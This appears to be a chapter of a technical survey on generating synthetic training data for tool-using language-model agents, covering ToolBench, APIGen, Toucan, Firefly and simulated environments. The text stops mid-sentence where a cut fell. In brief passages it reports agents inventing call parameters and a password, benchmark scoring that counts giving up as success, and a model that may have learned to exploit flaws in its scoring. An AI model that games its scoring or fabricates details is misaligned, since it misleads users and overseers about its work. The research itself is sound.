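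## ToolBench and the errors in data generated for 16,464 web APIs

The most direct way to cover thousands of obscure tools is to have a model write examples for all of them. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) did this with ChatGPT. Their data set, ToolBench, has 126,486 worked examples that draw on 16,464 web APIs, and it was the first to cover thousands of real, working APIs without annotators. At API-Bank's price of $8 per dialogue, the same number of examples from human annotators would have cost about $1 million.

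ToolLLaMA, the student model trained on ToolBench, is long obsolete, and its original scores were inflated. Other researchers have since checked the data, the APIs and the scoring, so a good deal is known about what went wrong.

### How ChatGPT wrote the examples

The APIs came from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers publish web services. A "tool" there is a bundle of related APIs. Qin and colleagues collected 53,190 APIs, called them, and dropped any that failed, responded slowly or returned junk such as raw HTML, which left fewer than a third.

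ChatGPT then wrote the requests. Its prompt contained the documentation for a few APIs and three examples from a set of 48 that people had written. Some requests used several APIs from one tool. For the rest, Qin and colleagues picked two to five tools from the same category (such as sports) or the same RapidAPI collection, because tools drawn at random from the whole marketplace were usually unrelated. The prompt told ChatGPT to make up any details the calls needed, such as an address or a company name. This produced nearly 200,000 requests.

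Finally, ChatGPT had to answer each request by calling the real APIs. It often failed when given only one attempt, because one bad call led to others. Qin and colleagues therefore let it back up and try again, using a depth-first search through a tree of possible steps.

One sample request in their prompt comes from someone who wants to name a kitten after Kobe and throw it a party, and who needs cat facts, NBA news and a hotel in Houston. Some of the hotel APIs are labelled "Deprecated". A search for an answer might go like this:

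```
Get all NBA news
└─ Get a random fact about cats
   ├─ properties/list (Deprecated)  → error → give up
   └─ locations/v3/search           → places in Houston → final answer
```

When ChatGPT gives up on the first hotel API, the program takes it back to the point just after the cat fact. The program then gives it a prompt that lists what it has already tried there, with an instruction to try something different. ChatGPT tries the location search, gets a usable result and writes an answer, and the successful path becomes a training example.

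A standard version of this search would generate several options at every step and rank them, which takes roughly *n* log *n* extra model calls for *n* options. Qin and colleagues found that the first option usually ranked highest anyway, so they skipped the ranking. An easy request then costs no more than a single attempt. (Backing up is safe when calls only look things up, but a hotel booking would still stand after the program had gone back a step.)

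In a trial, ChatGPT passed 35.3% of requests with one attempt each and 63.8% with the tree search. When it made repeated fresh attempts at the same total cost as the tree search, it passed 44.5%. Qin and colleagues kept the examples that passed, about 64% of the total.

### Tests on unseen APIs

ToolLLaMA is LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on these examples. In the original tests, it passed 66.7% of requests, compared with 64.8% for ChatGPT and 71.1% for GPT-4, all with the tree search. Alpaca, the base model for Lynx, passed none.

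However, an agent could pass without doing what the user asked. If the evaluator, which was also ChatGPT, decided the available APIs could not satisfy a request, giving up counted as a pass. In *AnyTool*, Du, Wei and Zhang (2024) supplied randomly chosen APIs for each request and got a pass rate of 99.0%. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran one group of 200 tests with ChatGPT as the agent. In one run, the evaluator marked only 17 answers as solving the task, but the pass rate was 50.5%.

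Both groups then rescored ToolLLaMA. Du and colleagues removed the unsolvable requests by hand and counted only solved ones as passes. Guo and colleagues kept the 765 of 1,100 requests that a panel of three models had judged solvable, and used GPT-4 as the evaluator.

| ToolLLaMA's pass rate | Qin and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool, seen in training | 57.0% | 29.4% | 44.5% |
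| One new tool, familiar category | 61.0% | 31.8% | 48.9% |
| One new tool, new category | 62.0% | 37.1% | 49.6% |
| Average, including requests for several tools | 66.7% | 25.6% | 46.6% |

Under Guo and colleagues' rules, ToolLLaMA no longer matches its teacher, which scored 63.0%. But ToolLLaMA did at least as well with unfamiliar tools as with familiar ones under all three sets of rules. This is good evidence that it could use an API from its description alone, though the tests made this easier by supplying the right APIs for each request.

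### The audit of the examples

In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) checked the training examples in ToolBench and ToolAlpaca against six criteria. ToolAlpaca is a smaller generated data set with cleaner documentation written by ChatGPT.

| Criterion | What it requires | Errors in ToolBench | Errors in ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The request includes every detail needed | 20.4% | 17.5% |
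| Coherence | The parts of the request belong together | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Solvability | The available APIs can satisfy the request | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| Parameter alignment | The calls have no missing or invented values | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| Sufficiency | The calls cover the whole request | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Minimality | There are no unnecessary calls | 45.1% | 15.9% |
| Any of the six | | 84.0% | 44.8% |

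In one example, the user wants a logo for a blog called The Creative Mind, but the call leaves the name blank. In another, the user asks about the weather in "a specific location" and the call looks up San Francisco. ChatGPT had ignored the instruction to make up a place for the request, so it made one up in the call. A student model trained on this example learns to guess missing details instead of asking for them, much like the GPT-3.5 agent that invented a password in API-Bank.

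The 47.9% is probably too high, because the checker was itself ChatGPT. Iskander and colleagues compared its verdicts with their own on 50 ToolBench examples. Only 63% of the parameter errors it flagged were real, although it caught 92% of the real ones. Correcting for both gives

0.479 × 0.63 / 0.92 ≈ 0.33

or about a third of the examples. The same correction gives 31% for ToolAlpaca, so better documentation may have done little to prevent this fault. It also lowers the share of ToolBench examples with any error from 84% to about 79%. These are rough estimates, since 50 examples is a small sample.

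The figures for bad requests are better supported. Five people read 674 of ToolBench's test requests and found that 27.6% lacked details, 21.5% were incoherent and 32.7% were unsolvable. They discarded 37.7% of the requests and repaired others, which left 420 for testing.

Iskander and colleagues then trained LLaMA-7B on different sets of examples. The original 73,000 examples gave a pass rate of 45%, a random 10,000 gave 35%, and 10,000 that met all six criteria gave 52%. The margins of error are around five points each way, so the filtered set was probably better than the original and almost certainly no worse.

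Most of the improvement came from removing bad requests. A set of 10,000 examples with sound requests but unchecked calls reached 49%. This is a little surprising given how many calls had errors, but vague requests often lead to invented parameters, so removing those requests tends to remove the bad calls too.

They also tried a filter that needs no list of criteria. It scores each example by how well the untrained student model handles seven simple requests after seeing that example. Training on the 10,000 lowest-scoring examples gave a pass rate of only 24%. Combining this filter with the six criteria gave 54%.

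The comparison somewhat favours the filtered sets, because the researchers had cleaned the test requests by the same standards. Filtering ToolAlpaca also brought no gain, as 2,000 selected examples gave 54% or 55% and all 4,200 gave 56%. The case for filtering is therefore strongest when most of the data is bad.

Parameters remain a weak point in newer generated data. *GenesisFunc* (2026) reports that they account for over 80% of the errors left after automated screening, so human experts still review those dialogues.

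### APIs that stopped working

In early 2024, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 write new calls to ToolBench's APIs. Only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the API was unavailable, and some because the project's key no longer gave access.

The disappearance of APIs harmed the tests more than the training examples, since a student model can still learn from a recorded call to an API that no longer exists. Researchers could no longer reproduce the published scores. Guo and colleagues then stored about 165,000 past API responses and had GPT-4 imitate any API that was neither in the store nor online. This made the scores stable, although *SilentProbe* (2026) points out that a benchmark with simulated tools cannot establish how well an agent handles the quirks of real ones.

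Estimates of how many APIs still work differ widely. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, collected RapidAPI's listings again, made 200 calls to each API that responded, and got usable data for about 7,500. *ToolGrad* (2025) counts 15,368 of ToolBench's APIs as usable, after removing some with names such as "test_for_test", but it used a lower standard, giving an agent ten tries to get one response that wasn't a failure. The number of APIs that reliably return something useful is probably much closer to 7,500.

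MCP servers have similar problems. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) describes a project that collected 64,611 servers and got only 37,288 running, even with AI agents to repair them. Servers that run seem to be more reliable. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) repeated 246 recorded trajectories on live servers and found that at most 26% of the calls had broken. More often, the call still worked but returned a different result.

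### Requests that nobody would make

Choosing tools from the same category did not guarantee a sensible request. One ToolBench user asks for details of every NBA player and then for a random Chuck Norris joke. Another, planning a surprise party, wants the email address of an Emma Watson at google.com and a product to give as a present, which the assistant must find by its registration number.

People are partly responsible for these errors. The prompt ruled out any request that used only one API, so ChatGPT had to combine whatever APIs it was given. One of the human-written examples asks for cricket articles on the health benefits of sport and also for the chemical elements associated with exercise. Only 48 such examples guided nearly 200,000 requests, so a flaw in a few of them could be repeated in a great many requests.

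*GOAT* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2025) starts from the way API calls in real tasks depend on earlier ones. For example, a user might want the keywords for the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. The keywords API needs the film's ID number, which the user won't know, so the agent must first search for the title. The search returns the ID, 278, which the agent uses in the second call.

Their method looks for such connections in the documentation. It draws a graph with an arrow from API *i* to parameter *k* of API *j* if the output of *i* can fill that parameter. It begins with every possible arrow and removes the bad ones in three stages:

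1. A small language model compares the descriptions of the output and the parameter, and the program drops pairs with little in common.
2. A larger model reads both APIs' documentation and judges whether the connection makes sense.
3. The larger model calls the first API and tries to use the result in a call to the second.

Min and colleagues checked the stages against 500 arrows they had labelled by hand. After the first stage, 25% of the remaining arrows were valid. After the third stage, 90% were valid, but the filtering had also removed 64% of the valid arrows. The resulting tasks are much cleaner but miss most of the possible combinations.

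The program then picks a connected group of up to four APIs and runs them in order. Afterwards, a model writes the request that those calls would answer. In ToolBench, the request came first, so the dataset kept only requests that ChatGPT could already solve. Summarising completed calls is also easier than planning them. With everything else unchanged, making the calls first raised Llama-2-13B's success rate from 5.0% to 7.0% on tasks with a film database and from 17.5% to 28.1% on tasks with Spotify.

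Mistakes still get through. One generated request is for the tax deductions on a data scientist's salary, but the answer gives the take-home pay of $105,000.

Min and colleagues also compared their data with ToolBench's, using Llama-3-8B as the student. On API-Bank's hardest level, the student succeeded on 34% of tasks without training, 44% after training on ToolBench and 64% after training on GOAT's data. GOAT had an advantage because it generated its 108 examples from API-Bank's own tools. In a fairer comparison, both data sets came from RapidAPI and the test used other APIs. The student then succeeded on 10% of the film tasks and 14.0% of the Spotify tasks after training on GOAT's data, compared with 5% and 10.5% after training on ToolBench. The differences are five tasks out of 100 and two out of 57, so they are only weak evidence that tasks built from dependencies teach more general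 skills. GOAT's generator, Llama-3-70B, was also newer than ToolBench's ChatGPT and may just have been better.

### What coverage of 16,464 APIs was worth

ToolBench covered far fewer than 16,464 APIs well. If each request uses two to five APIs, as the prompt required, the average API appears in 15 to 38 examples. Only 16% of the examples passed the audit's automated checks, which leaves roughly two to six sound examples per API, and many of those APIs no longer work.

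ToolLLaMA's test results also cast doubt on the need for such coverage. It did as well with new categories as with tools from its training, so training on examples of a particular API apparently did little to help it use that API. It had learned a general routine of reading a description, filling in a call and using the result. Varied examples probably help a model learn this routine, as Lv and colleagues' experiment with altered tools suggests. But neither Qin and colleagues nor Iskander and colleagues varied only the number of APIs, so a thousand well-documented APIs might have taught the routine just as well.

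ToolBench has been more useful as raw material. *ToolSearcher* (2026) uses it to train a model that finds tools, but first removes unnatural requests, especially those that reveal the API's name. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) went back to RapidAPI, selected working APIs with meaningful output, and rewrote vague descriptions to match what the APIs returned. GOAT's own benchmark uses 830 RapidAPI APIs, about 5% of ToolBench's total, and people checked its tasks. Later projects such as APIGen-MT and Toucan also generate their examples, but keep only those that pass much stricter checks.

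## APIGen-MT and Toucan, which keep only the examples that pass checks

An example could enter ToolBench with an invented parameter or an unanswerable request because ChatGPT did the final check on its own output. Since 2024, researchers have applied stricter checks to generated examples and discarded those that fail. The remaining data is cleaner, but the checks also determine which tools and tasks a student model is trained on.

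### Three checks on a single call

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, began by cleaning up ToolBench's tools. They dropped APIs that no longer worked, had garbled documentation or took no parameters. This cut the 16,464 APIs to 3,539, and they added 134 Python functions. A model then wrote requests, each with the function call (or calls) that should answer it. Every pair had to pass three checks:

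1. Format: a program confirms that the output parses and uses only functions and arguments that exist.
2. Execution: the program runs the call and drops it if it returns an error.
3. Meaning: a second model reads the request, the call and the result, and decides whether they fit together.

Each generator model had a target of 40,000 pairs. The losses for three of them were:

| Generator | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed meaning | Kept |
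|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 (34%) |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 (66%) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 (84%) |

The third check still rejected 21% of the Mixtral-8x22B pairs that ran without an error. For example, if a user asks about the weather in Paris and Rome, a lookup for Paris alone will run but answer only half of the request.

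The public data set contains about 60,000 pairs from the two stronger generators. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on APIGen's data ranked sixth on BFCL in 2024, ahead of GPT-4o. But each pair ends with the call, so an agent cannot learn from it what to do with the result or when to ask a question.

### A verified answer, then a conversation

Whole conversations are harder to generate because one bad step can spoil everything after it. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, only about 60% of conversations will have no mistakes. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore determines the correct answer before generating any dialogue.

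The first phase produces a blueprint of the task. Prabhakar and colleagues used the shop and airline from τ-bench. As in *ASTRA*, their program finds sequences of calls by random walks through a graph of tools, but it leaves out combinations that the rules forbid. It adds some of the customer records and rules, and a description of an imaginary person. From this material, a model writes the user's instructions, the calls the agent must make and the facts it must report. The blueprint focuses on calls that change the database, so the agent can look up information in any way.

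A program then checks the format, runs the calls and records their effect on the database. The researchers also translated the written policies into Python tests, which catch calls that break a rule. Finally, several models vote on whether the calls match the instructions and whether both make sense. A blueprint that fails goes back to the generator with a summary of its faults.

In the second phase, one model plays the customer and another, such as GPT-4o, plays the agent. The customer model is given the instructions but no information about the tools, and it reveals the details gradually. The program keeps the conversation only if the final database and the agent's answers match the blueprint. For Yusuf Rossi's request, the blueprint would contain a single exchange of both the keyboard and the thermostat. If the agent exchanged only the keyboard, the final database would be wrong, and the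 program would exclude the conversation from the training data.

The Python tests check the blueprint's calls, though, not the conversation. As in τ-bench, an agent would apparently still pass if it made the right exchange without asking the customer to confirm it.

Prabhakar and colleagues released 5,000 of these conversations and trained models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The best of them beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on τ-bench and BFCL. The BFCL result is better evidence of general skill, because the training conversations used τ-bench's tools and rules.

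### Toucan's 1.5 million trajectories

Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025), in *TOUCAN*, used real MCP servers and produced 1,527,259 trajectories, of which 567,262 have several turns of conversation. Their pipeline has five stages:

1. Servers: from about 2,800 candidates, they kept 871 that ran remotely and needed no API key or account. They then tried each tool with test questions and dropped servers with faulty tools, which left 495 servers with more than 2,000 tools.
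2. Tasks: five open models wrote requests that needed up to three tools, from one server or several. Some requests combined tools from 25 servers that the researchers had picked by hand.
3. Task filter: the model Kimi-K2 graded each request from 1 to 5 on six scales, such as realism and the difficulty of choosing the tools. The researchers chose it after comparing several models' grades with human grades on 50 examples.
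4. Trajectories: three teachers (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-32B) carried out the tasks on the live servers.
5. Trajectory filter: fixed rules removed attempts with no tool calls, failed tool responses or failed connections. GPT-OSS-120B, itself one of the teachers, then graded the rest for completeness and conciseness.

Three extensions create more tasks and send them through the later stages again. The first gives the agent the wrong set of tools for a request and keeps only the attempts in which it calls no tools. The second rewrites tasks for different characters or adds constraints. The third splits a task over several turns or adds follow-up questions.

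Toucan filtered its candidate servers twice, removing 69% of them and then 43% of the remainder. For the later stages, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) compared Toucan's method with their own in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* and report that only 15% of the trajectories from Toucan's method were valid.

Some poor examples still got into the public data set. In one record, a user asked an agent to review a policy document, update its dates and add footnotes. The agent used only one of the three required tools and scored 2 out of 5 for completeness. The record includes these grades, so anyone who trains on Toucan can choose a stricter cut-off. Xu and colleagues did this by requiring top marks for the request's quality and realism, at least 4 for completeness and conciseness, and the use of every required tool. They then trained on a sample of 119,300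 trajectories, 8% of the total.

The resulting models, all fine-tuned from Qwen2.5, improved on average on all three of these benchmarks:

| Model size | BFCL v3 | τ-bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 55.1% → 58.3% | 15.0% → 22.5% | 16.1% → 17.8% |
| 14 billion | 57.7% → 65.1% | 30.9% → 35.2% | 24.5% → 30.4% |
| 32 billion | 61.7% → 70.5% | 38.8% → 42.3% | 29.4% → 31.6% |

The averages don't show that the smallest model fell from 16.7% to 10.5% on τ²-bench's phone support tasks, while the other two barely changed. But the models also improved on MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 11 real servers, most of which were absent from the training data because they need special configuration. This is fairly good evidence that training on many servers helps models use new ones.

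Without the extensions, training on data from the first five stages made the model worse on two tests. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model on the single-turn trajectories alone, its score on τ-bench's shop tasks fell from 44.5% to 37.0%. It also correctly handled only 46.9% of BFCL's requests that no available tool can answer, down from 68.5%. The filter had removed every attempt without a tool call, so the training data had no examples of an agent declining to use a tool. Adding the impossible requests to the training data raised the BFCL score to 77.9%, and the full mixture, including the longer conversations, raised the shop score to 48.5%.

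Toucan has an average of about 3,000 trajectories per server, far more than the few dozen examples that ToolBench had for a typical API, but it deliberately distributes them unevenly. It used Smithery's usage statistics to help choose servers for single-server tasks, and it gave extra tasks to the 25 hand-picked servers.

### Running the tools before writing the task

Toucan's generators wrote each request from the tool descriptions, before anyone knew whether the tools could answer it. GOAT had already shown that a pipeline can make the calls first and then write the request, and two projects from 2026 developed this idea further.

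In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 servers, of which about 900 listed any tools. They kept 240 servers, with 993 tools, that needed no login, stored nothing between calls, had clear documentation and did something useful. A model judged which tools' outputs could serve as inputs to other tools, producing about 83,000 links. In a pilot without these links, the exploring model chose unrelated tools, and nearly every resulting task needed only one step.

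In the full run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the tools by following the links and calling live servers. It then selected some of the recorded calls and wrote a question that could be answered from their results. In one exploration, it looked up when amazon.com and netflix.com were registered, and the question was which came first and by how many years. The records give 1994 for Amazon and 1997 for Netflix, so the answer is Amazon, by three years.

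An audit by Lu and colleagues found errors in some of these labels, which they describe as correct by construction. Another model had accepted 5,144 of the 9,275 candidate tasks. People then judged 50 accepted and 50 rejected tasks without knowing which were which. Of the accepted tasks, 78% had clear instructions, a single defensible answer and a label fully supported by the tools' output, compared with 38% of the rejected ones. The labels alone were sound in 80% of the accepted tasks. Although the tool results are real, the model that turns them into a question and an answer can make mistakes.

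These figures give a rough estimate of what the filter did:

- good tasks accepted: 5,144 × 0.78 ≈ 4,010
- good tasks rejected: 4,131 × 0.38 ≈ 1,570

About 60% of the candidates were good before filtering. The filter raised this to 78%, but it threw away more than a quarter of the good tasks. Given that the whole job cost about $47,000, or $9 per accepted task, those losses were not trivial. (API-Bank's human dialogues cost $8 each, although Firefly's price also includes a stored set of real tool results for use in training.)

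Reinforcement learning on the tasks raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 28.1% to 41.5% on Firefly tasks it had not seen, and from 19.4% to 26.0% on MCP-Atlas.

Ouajdi and colleagues start from an abstract plan instead of free exploration. A plan might be to identify something, retrieve data about it and analyse the data. Their program, SyntheticAgentTraceQA, fills each slot with a compatible tool, such as one that finds a company, one that fetches its accounts and one that calculates growth. It then picks real values, runs the calls and discards the attempt if any call fails. If every call succeeds, a model then writes three versions of the user's question, from explicit to vague.

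SyntheticAgentTraceQA reports that 80.8% of its trajectories were valid, compared with 15% for Toucan, and that each accepted trajectory cost $0.05 rather than $0.12. Its program rules out incompatible tools before running anything, which probably contributes to the high rate. It also used only four sets of tools, three of them a company's own. The training results can't be compared fairly either, because each pipeline's student model was evaluated on a test made by the same pipeline. SyntheticAgentTraceQA's student gained more in choosing the right tools, and Toucan's gained more in the share of tasks it finished.

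A drawback of this method, which Toucan's avoids, is that a program chooses the calls, so a model has to write the reasoning for them afterwards. Ouajdi and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples with and without this reasoning as a target. Training without the reasoning raised the share of test tasks on which the model gave any answer from 53.5% to 86.0%, while training with it lowered the share to 17.5%. Even the better model reproduced only 8% of the numbers in the reference answers, so the additional answers were not necessarily correct.

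### What a check for success misses

A trajectory can pass all of these checks and still give a student model little to learn from. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 34,772 trajectories that had passed its own checks. Of these, 40.9% contained at most two decisions that a student could learn from. Only 10.0% contained a sound decision after a real error, so a student would get little practice in recovering from mistakes.

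Success also doesn't show that the agent had good reason for each step. In one of their examples, a customer asks to exchange a bottle and a lamp, then confirms only the lamp. The shop's software would accept either exchange, even though the customer confirmed only one. A teacher model may also have used an order number that the student model could not have known, which trains the student to guess.

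Hu and colleagues therefore decide step by step what the student should imitate. For step *t*, they set

mₜ = R · Q · eₜ · vₜ

where each factor is 1 or 0. *R* is 1 if the whole task succeeded, and *Q* is 1 if the required actions happened in the right order. *eₜ* is 1 if the step ran without an error, and *vₜ* is 1 if the tool and any identifiers came from information the agent could see. Fine-tuning counts only the steps where *mₜ* is 1. A failed call stays in the conversation, so the student sees the error and learns the recovery without learning to repeat the mistake.

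They also generate tasks for patterns that are rare in the pool, for instance by making an email lookup fail so that the agent must ask for a name and zip code. To test each part of the method, they trained Qwen3-8B with and without it and averaged the scores on τ-bench, τ²-bench and BFCL:

| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Add trajectories with rare patterns | 69.1 | 72.6 |
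| Imitate only the justified steps | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Select for variety instead of at random | 68.2 | 70.6 |
| Give each trajectory equal weight | 59.9 | 68.0 |

The largest gain came from giving each conversation equal weight in training. A long conversation can become many training examples, so it would otherwise dominate.

The comparison of selection methods is the most useful one for coverage, because both versions had 14,819 trajectories and the same amount of text to imitate. Selecting for variety covered 942 more patterns than random selection. It raised the score by 5.9 points on τ-bench and 1.7 on τ²-bench, but lowered it by 0.6 on BFCL. If a pattern occurs only once among *N* trajectories and the developer keeps *B* of them at random, the chance of losing it is 1 − *B*/*N*, which here is 57%.

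The smaller gains could be partly luck, because each version had only one training run and a single airline task in τ²-bench changes the average by 0.56 points. The average fell from 72.3 to 69.4 when more repetition of each pattern increased the selection from 13,986 to 15,805 trajectories.

Wang and colleagues built SENTINEL to create new tasks that target the student's recent failures. For example, if the student keeps choosing the wrong version of a product, the new tasks include several similar products. Early in training, the student often left out a required action. Later, its mistakes were more often about policy, such as failing to ask for confirmation.

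They compared this with reinforcement learning on a general set of generated tasks, using τ²-bench's shop:

| Reinforcement learning | Starting from Qwen3-4B | Starting after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 74.3% |
| General tasks | 69.0% | 68.1% |
| Tasks aimed at failures | 74.9% | 78.1% |

The general tasks helped the weaker model a little and made the fine-tuned one worse. Wang and colleagues think the fine-tuned model may have fallen into repetitive tool calls or learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. The targeted tasks helped both, which suggests that a strong model needs tasks chosen for its weaknesses. But these results come from one domain, and the training used the same tools and policies as the test, with different customers and orders.

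These scores also aren't comparable with Firefly's. Lu and colleagues tested the same untrained model on the same shop and got 49.1%, 17 points less than Wang and colleagues did. That gap is larger than the improvement either group reports for the shop, and probably comes from differences in the simulated customer and other settings.

### Whether the checks remove rare tools and hard tasks

Filters can be expected to remove hard tasks because the teacher fails them more often. Suppose half of the tasks are hard, and the teacher solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. After one attempt at each, hard tasks make up 25% of the successful trajectories. Giving the teacher four attempts at each task and keeping one success per task would raise this to about 43%, at up to four times the cost.

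Firefly labels only 3.5% of its accepted tasks as hard, which fits this pattern. But this is weak evidence against the filter, because the exploration may have produced few hard tasks in the first place. Similarly, Hu and colleagues' short trajectories show that the checked pool had little variety, but not that the checks caused it.

There is even less evidence about rare tools. APIGen reports losses by generator and type of check, and Toucan reports them by stage, but neither breaks them down by how much people use the tools. Removing servers that return an error on a test question probably excludes obscure servers more often than popular ones, since popular servers have more users to report faults. The rule against logins and API keys has the opposite effect. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it excluded GitHub and Notion, which are among the most widely used services. The official servers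 that receive most downloads in Stein's census often belong to companies whose services require an account, so data sets with this rule may miss many popular servers as well as rare ones.

The filters exclude certain kinds of work. Firefly's ban on servers that store anything between calls rules out most tools for booking a room, updating a calendar or editing a customer's record, leaving mostly tools that look things up. APIGen-MT's tasks, by contrast, mainly involve changing records, but by Lu and colleagues' count they cover only 28 tools. A copy of a database is easy to reset after every attempt, unlike a live service with real customers.

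Selecting for variety does not necessarily ensure that rare tools are covered. Hu and colleagues' patterns leave out the tools' names, so a lookup followed by an update counts as the same pattern whether it occurs in a popular shop system or an obscure laboratory one. Wang and colleagues warn that training on observed failures does not guarantee coverage of rare situations. A developer could set a minimum number of examples for each tool, which would at least reveal the tools whose examples never pass. Someone would then have to find out whether the tool, the teacher or the check caused the failures.

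## Training on simulated tools and simulated users

Toucan's trajectories came from 495 real servers, but its creators had to leave out any service that needed a login. Reinforcement learning makes real services even less practical because the agent has to make so many calls, and no airline would let a partly trained agent make bookings on that scale. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 15,096 tasks, with 16 attempts at each task and two passes through the set. At about 13 exchanges per attempt, that is more than six million exchanges with tools or users.

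Services that only look things up are also hard to use in training. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* that live MCP servers are costly and slow to call, and hard to keep running. Companies may refuse to connect a model to their systems because of the risk to their data, as Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) note in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*. Many other applications have no public API.

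Some developers invent tools by having a model write working programs that read and change a database. Others skip the program and have a model read each tool call and make up a reply.

### Tools that run as code

Fang and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, collected more than 30,000 API descriptions from ToolBench, APIGen and the company's own collection. They kept the descriptions and built new software behind them:

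1. A program compares the tools' parameters and links any two tools whose parameters are similar enough.
2. A clustering algorithm divides the linked tools into more than 1,000 domains, and a model checks the links within each one.
3. A database is designed for each domain from its tools' parameters, and each tool becomes a piece of Python code that reads or changes that database.

When they did this for domains from τ-bench, they found the generated code very similar to the benchmark's own.

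*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates its tools from scratch. A model uses the names of 100 popular websites to generate 1,000 applications, such as shops and travel services, and writes ten tasks for each. It then designs a database that can support those tasks, fills it with sample records, and writes the tools and the checks. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. The finished environments have 35,062 tools in total and average about 2,000 lines of code each. With GPT-5 as the generator, the whole process cost about $57 per 100 samples.

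Yusuf Rossi's keyboard exchange is the sort of task that suits this method. The model would write the request first, then create tables for customers, orders and products, including a delivered order and a replacement keyboard in stock. A simplified version of the exchange tool might be:

```
def exchange_item(order_id, old_item, new_item):
    order = database.get(order_id)
    if order.status != "delivered":
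        return "Error: order is not delivered"
    order.replace(old_item, new_item)
    order.status = "exchange requested"
    return order
```

A second exchange on the same order fails because the first one changes the order's status, as happened with Rossi's thermostat. Any agent that starts from the same database and makes the same calls gets the same results.

Generated software has bugs, however. To save money, Wang and colleagues accepted errors in up to 10% of the output at each stage. After each attempt, code compares the database before and after, and a model then gives the final verdict. One of the four possible verdicts is that the environment failed, not the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.6% of the tasks, but we can't tell from that figure how many of the others were hard and how many were broken. Even so, the researchers report that agents trained only in these environments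 did well on three benchmarks that the environments weren't designed for.

Fang and colleagues used their environments for fine-tuning. As in APIGen-MT, a filter kept the simulated conversations that left the database in the correct state. If a task didn't change the database, the agent's calls had to match the planned ones exactly. This rule is safe, but it discards any conversation in which the agent found the right information through different calls. The filter kept conversations in which a call failed and the agent recovered.

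The resulting models, called AgentScaler, improved on the Qwen3 models they started from:

| Test | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, shop | 56.1% → 62.3% | 41.2% → 58.8% | 58.8% → 70.2% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 52.0% → 56.0% | 30.5% → 44.0% | 58.0% → 60.0% |
| τ²-bench, phone support | 28.7% → 48.2% | 23.5% → 45.4% | 26.3% → 55.3% |
| ACEBench, overall | 49.5% → 65.9% | 65.9% → 67.4% | 67.2% → 75.7% |

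The phone support results are the most impressive, because Toucan's data had barely helped there. The researchers had built versions of some τ-bench domains, but τ-bench has no phone support domain, so these results are also better evidence of general skill.

On ACEBench, another test of tool use, the smallest model's score for handling ambiguous or incomplete instructions fell from 84.7% to 76.7%, and the largest model's fell from 86.7% to 82.7%. The training apparently made these two models better at calling tools but slightly worse at noticing when they shouldn't call one yet.

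### Tools whose replies a model makes up

It is hard to write a small program that behaves like a search engine. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a trade-off between simulating tools with code, which gives consistent results but covers only what someone can program, and simulating them with a model, which can imitate almost anything but is less predictable.

Lyu and colleagues use Qwen3-235B to generate tasks. For each task, the model takes a description of an imaginary person and describes how that person would do some job. It generates the tools for the job (about four per task) and something the agent must not do. Then it makes the request vague and moves the missing details into a private note for the simulated user. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, simulates both the user and the tools.

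One task is to produce a weekly newsletter for an elderly person. According to the private note, this person prefers speaking to typing and can record messages of up to 90 seconds. The agent must confirm that a recording is short enough before transcribing it. In the published example, the agent asks, and the user replies that the recording lasts 85 seconds and provides a link. The transcription tool returns a few lines about planting marigolds. The agent then finds a Wordsworth quotation, gets a description of a family photo, assembles the newsletter and creates an audio version.

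There was no recording or photo. The model simulating the tools made up the marigolds and the picture, and it would probably have made up similar content for a broken link. The simulated user also breaks character when the agent first asks for details. It mentions the voice message and offers to transcribe it, which is the agent's job.

In reinforcement learning, a model simulating the tools may give the same call a helpful reply in one attempt and a useless one in the next, which makes the difference in scores partly luck. Lyu and colleagues therefore keep a list of every call made for a task and its reply. The model simulating the tools reads the list first and reuses the old reply if the new call means the same thing. The list averages only 30 entries per task, so it fits in the prompt.

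The reward for an attempt is

R = F × (S + U) / 2

where *F* is 0 if the agent did the forbidden thing and 1 otherwise, *S* is the share of steps completed, and *U* is the share of necessary questions asked. The newsletter has seven steps and five questions. An agent that manages six and four of them gets (6/7 + 4/5) / 2, or about 0.83, but it gets nothing if it transcribes the recording without asking about its length. The reward can still miss things. In the example, the agent creates the audio version after putting the newsletter together, so the newsletter has no link to it, but the agent has completed both steps on the list.

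The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on these tasks along with 4,000 maths and search problems. They also tested what happened without the vague requests:

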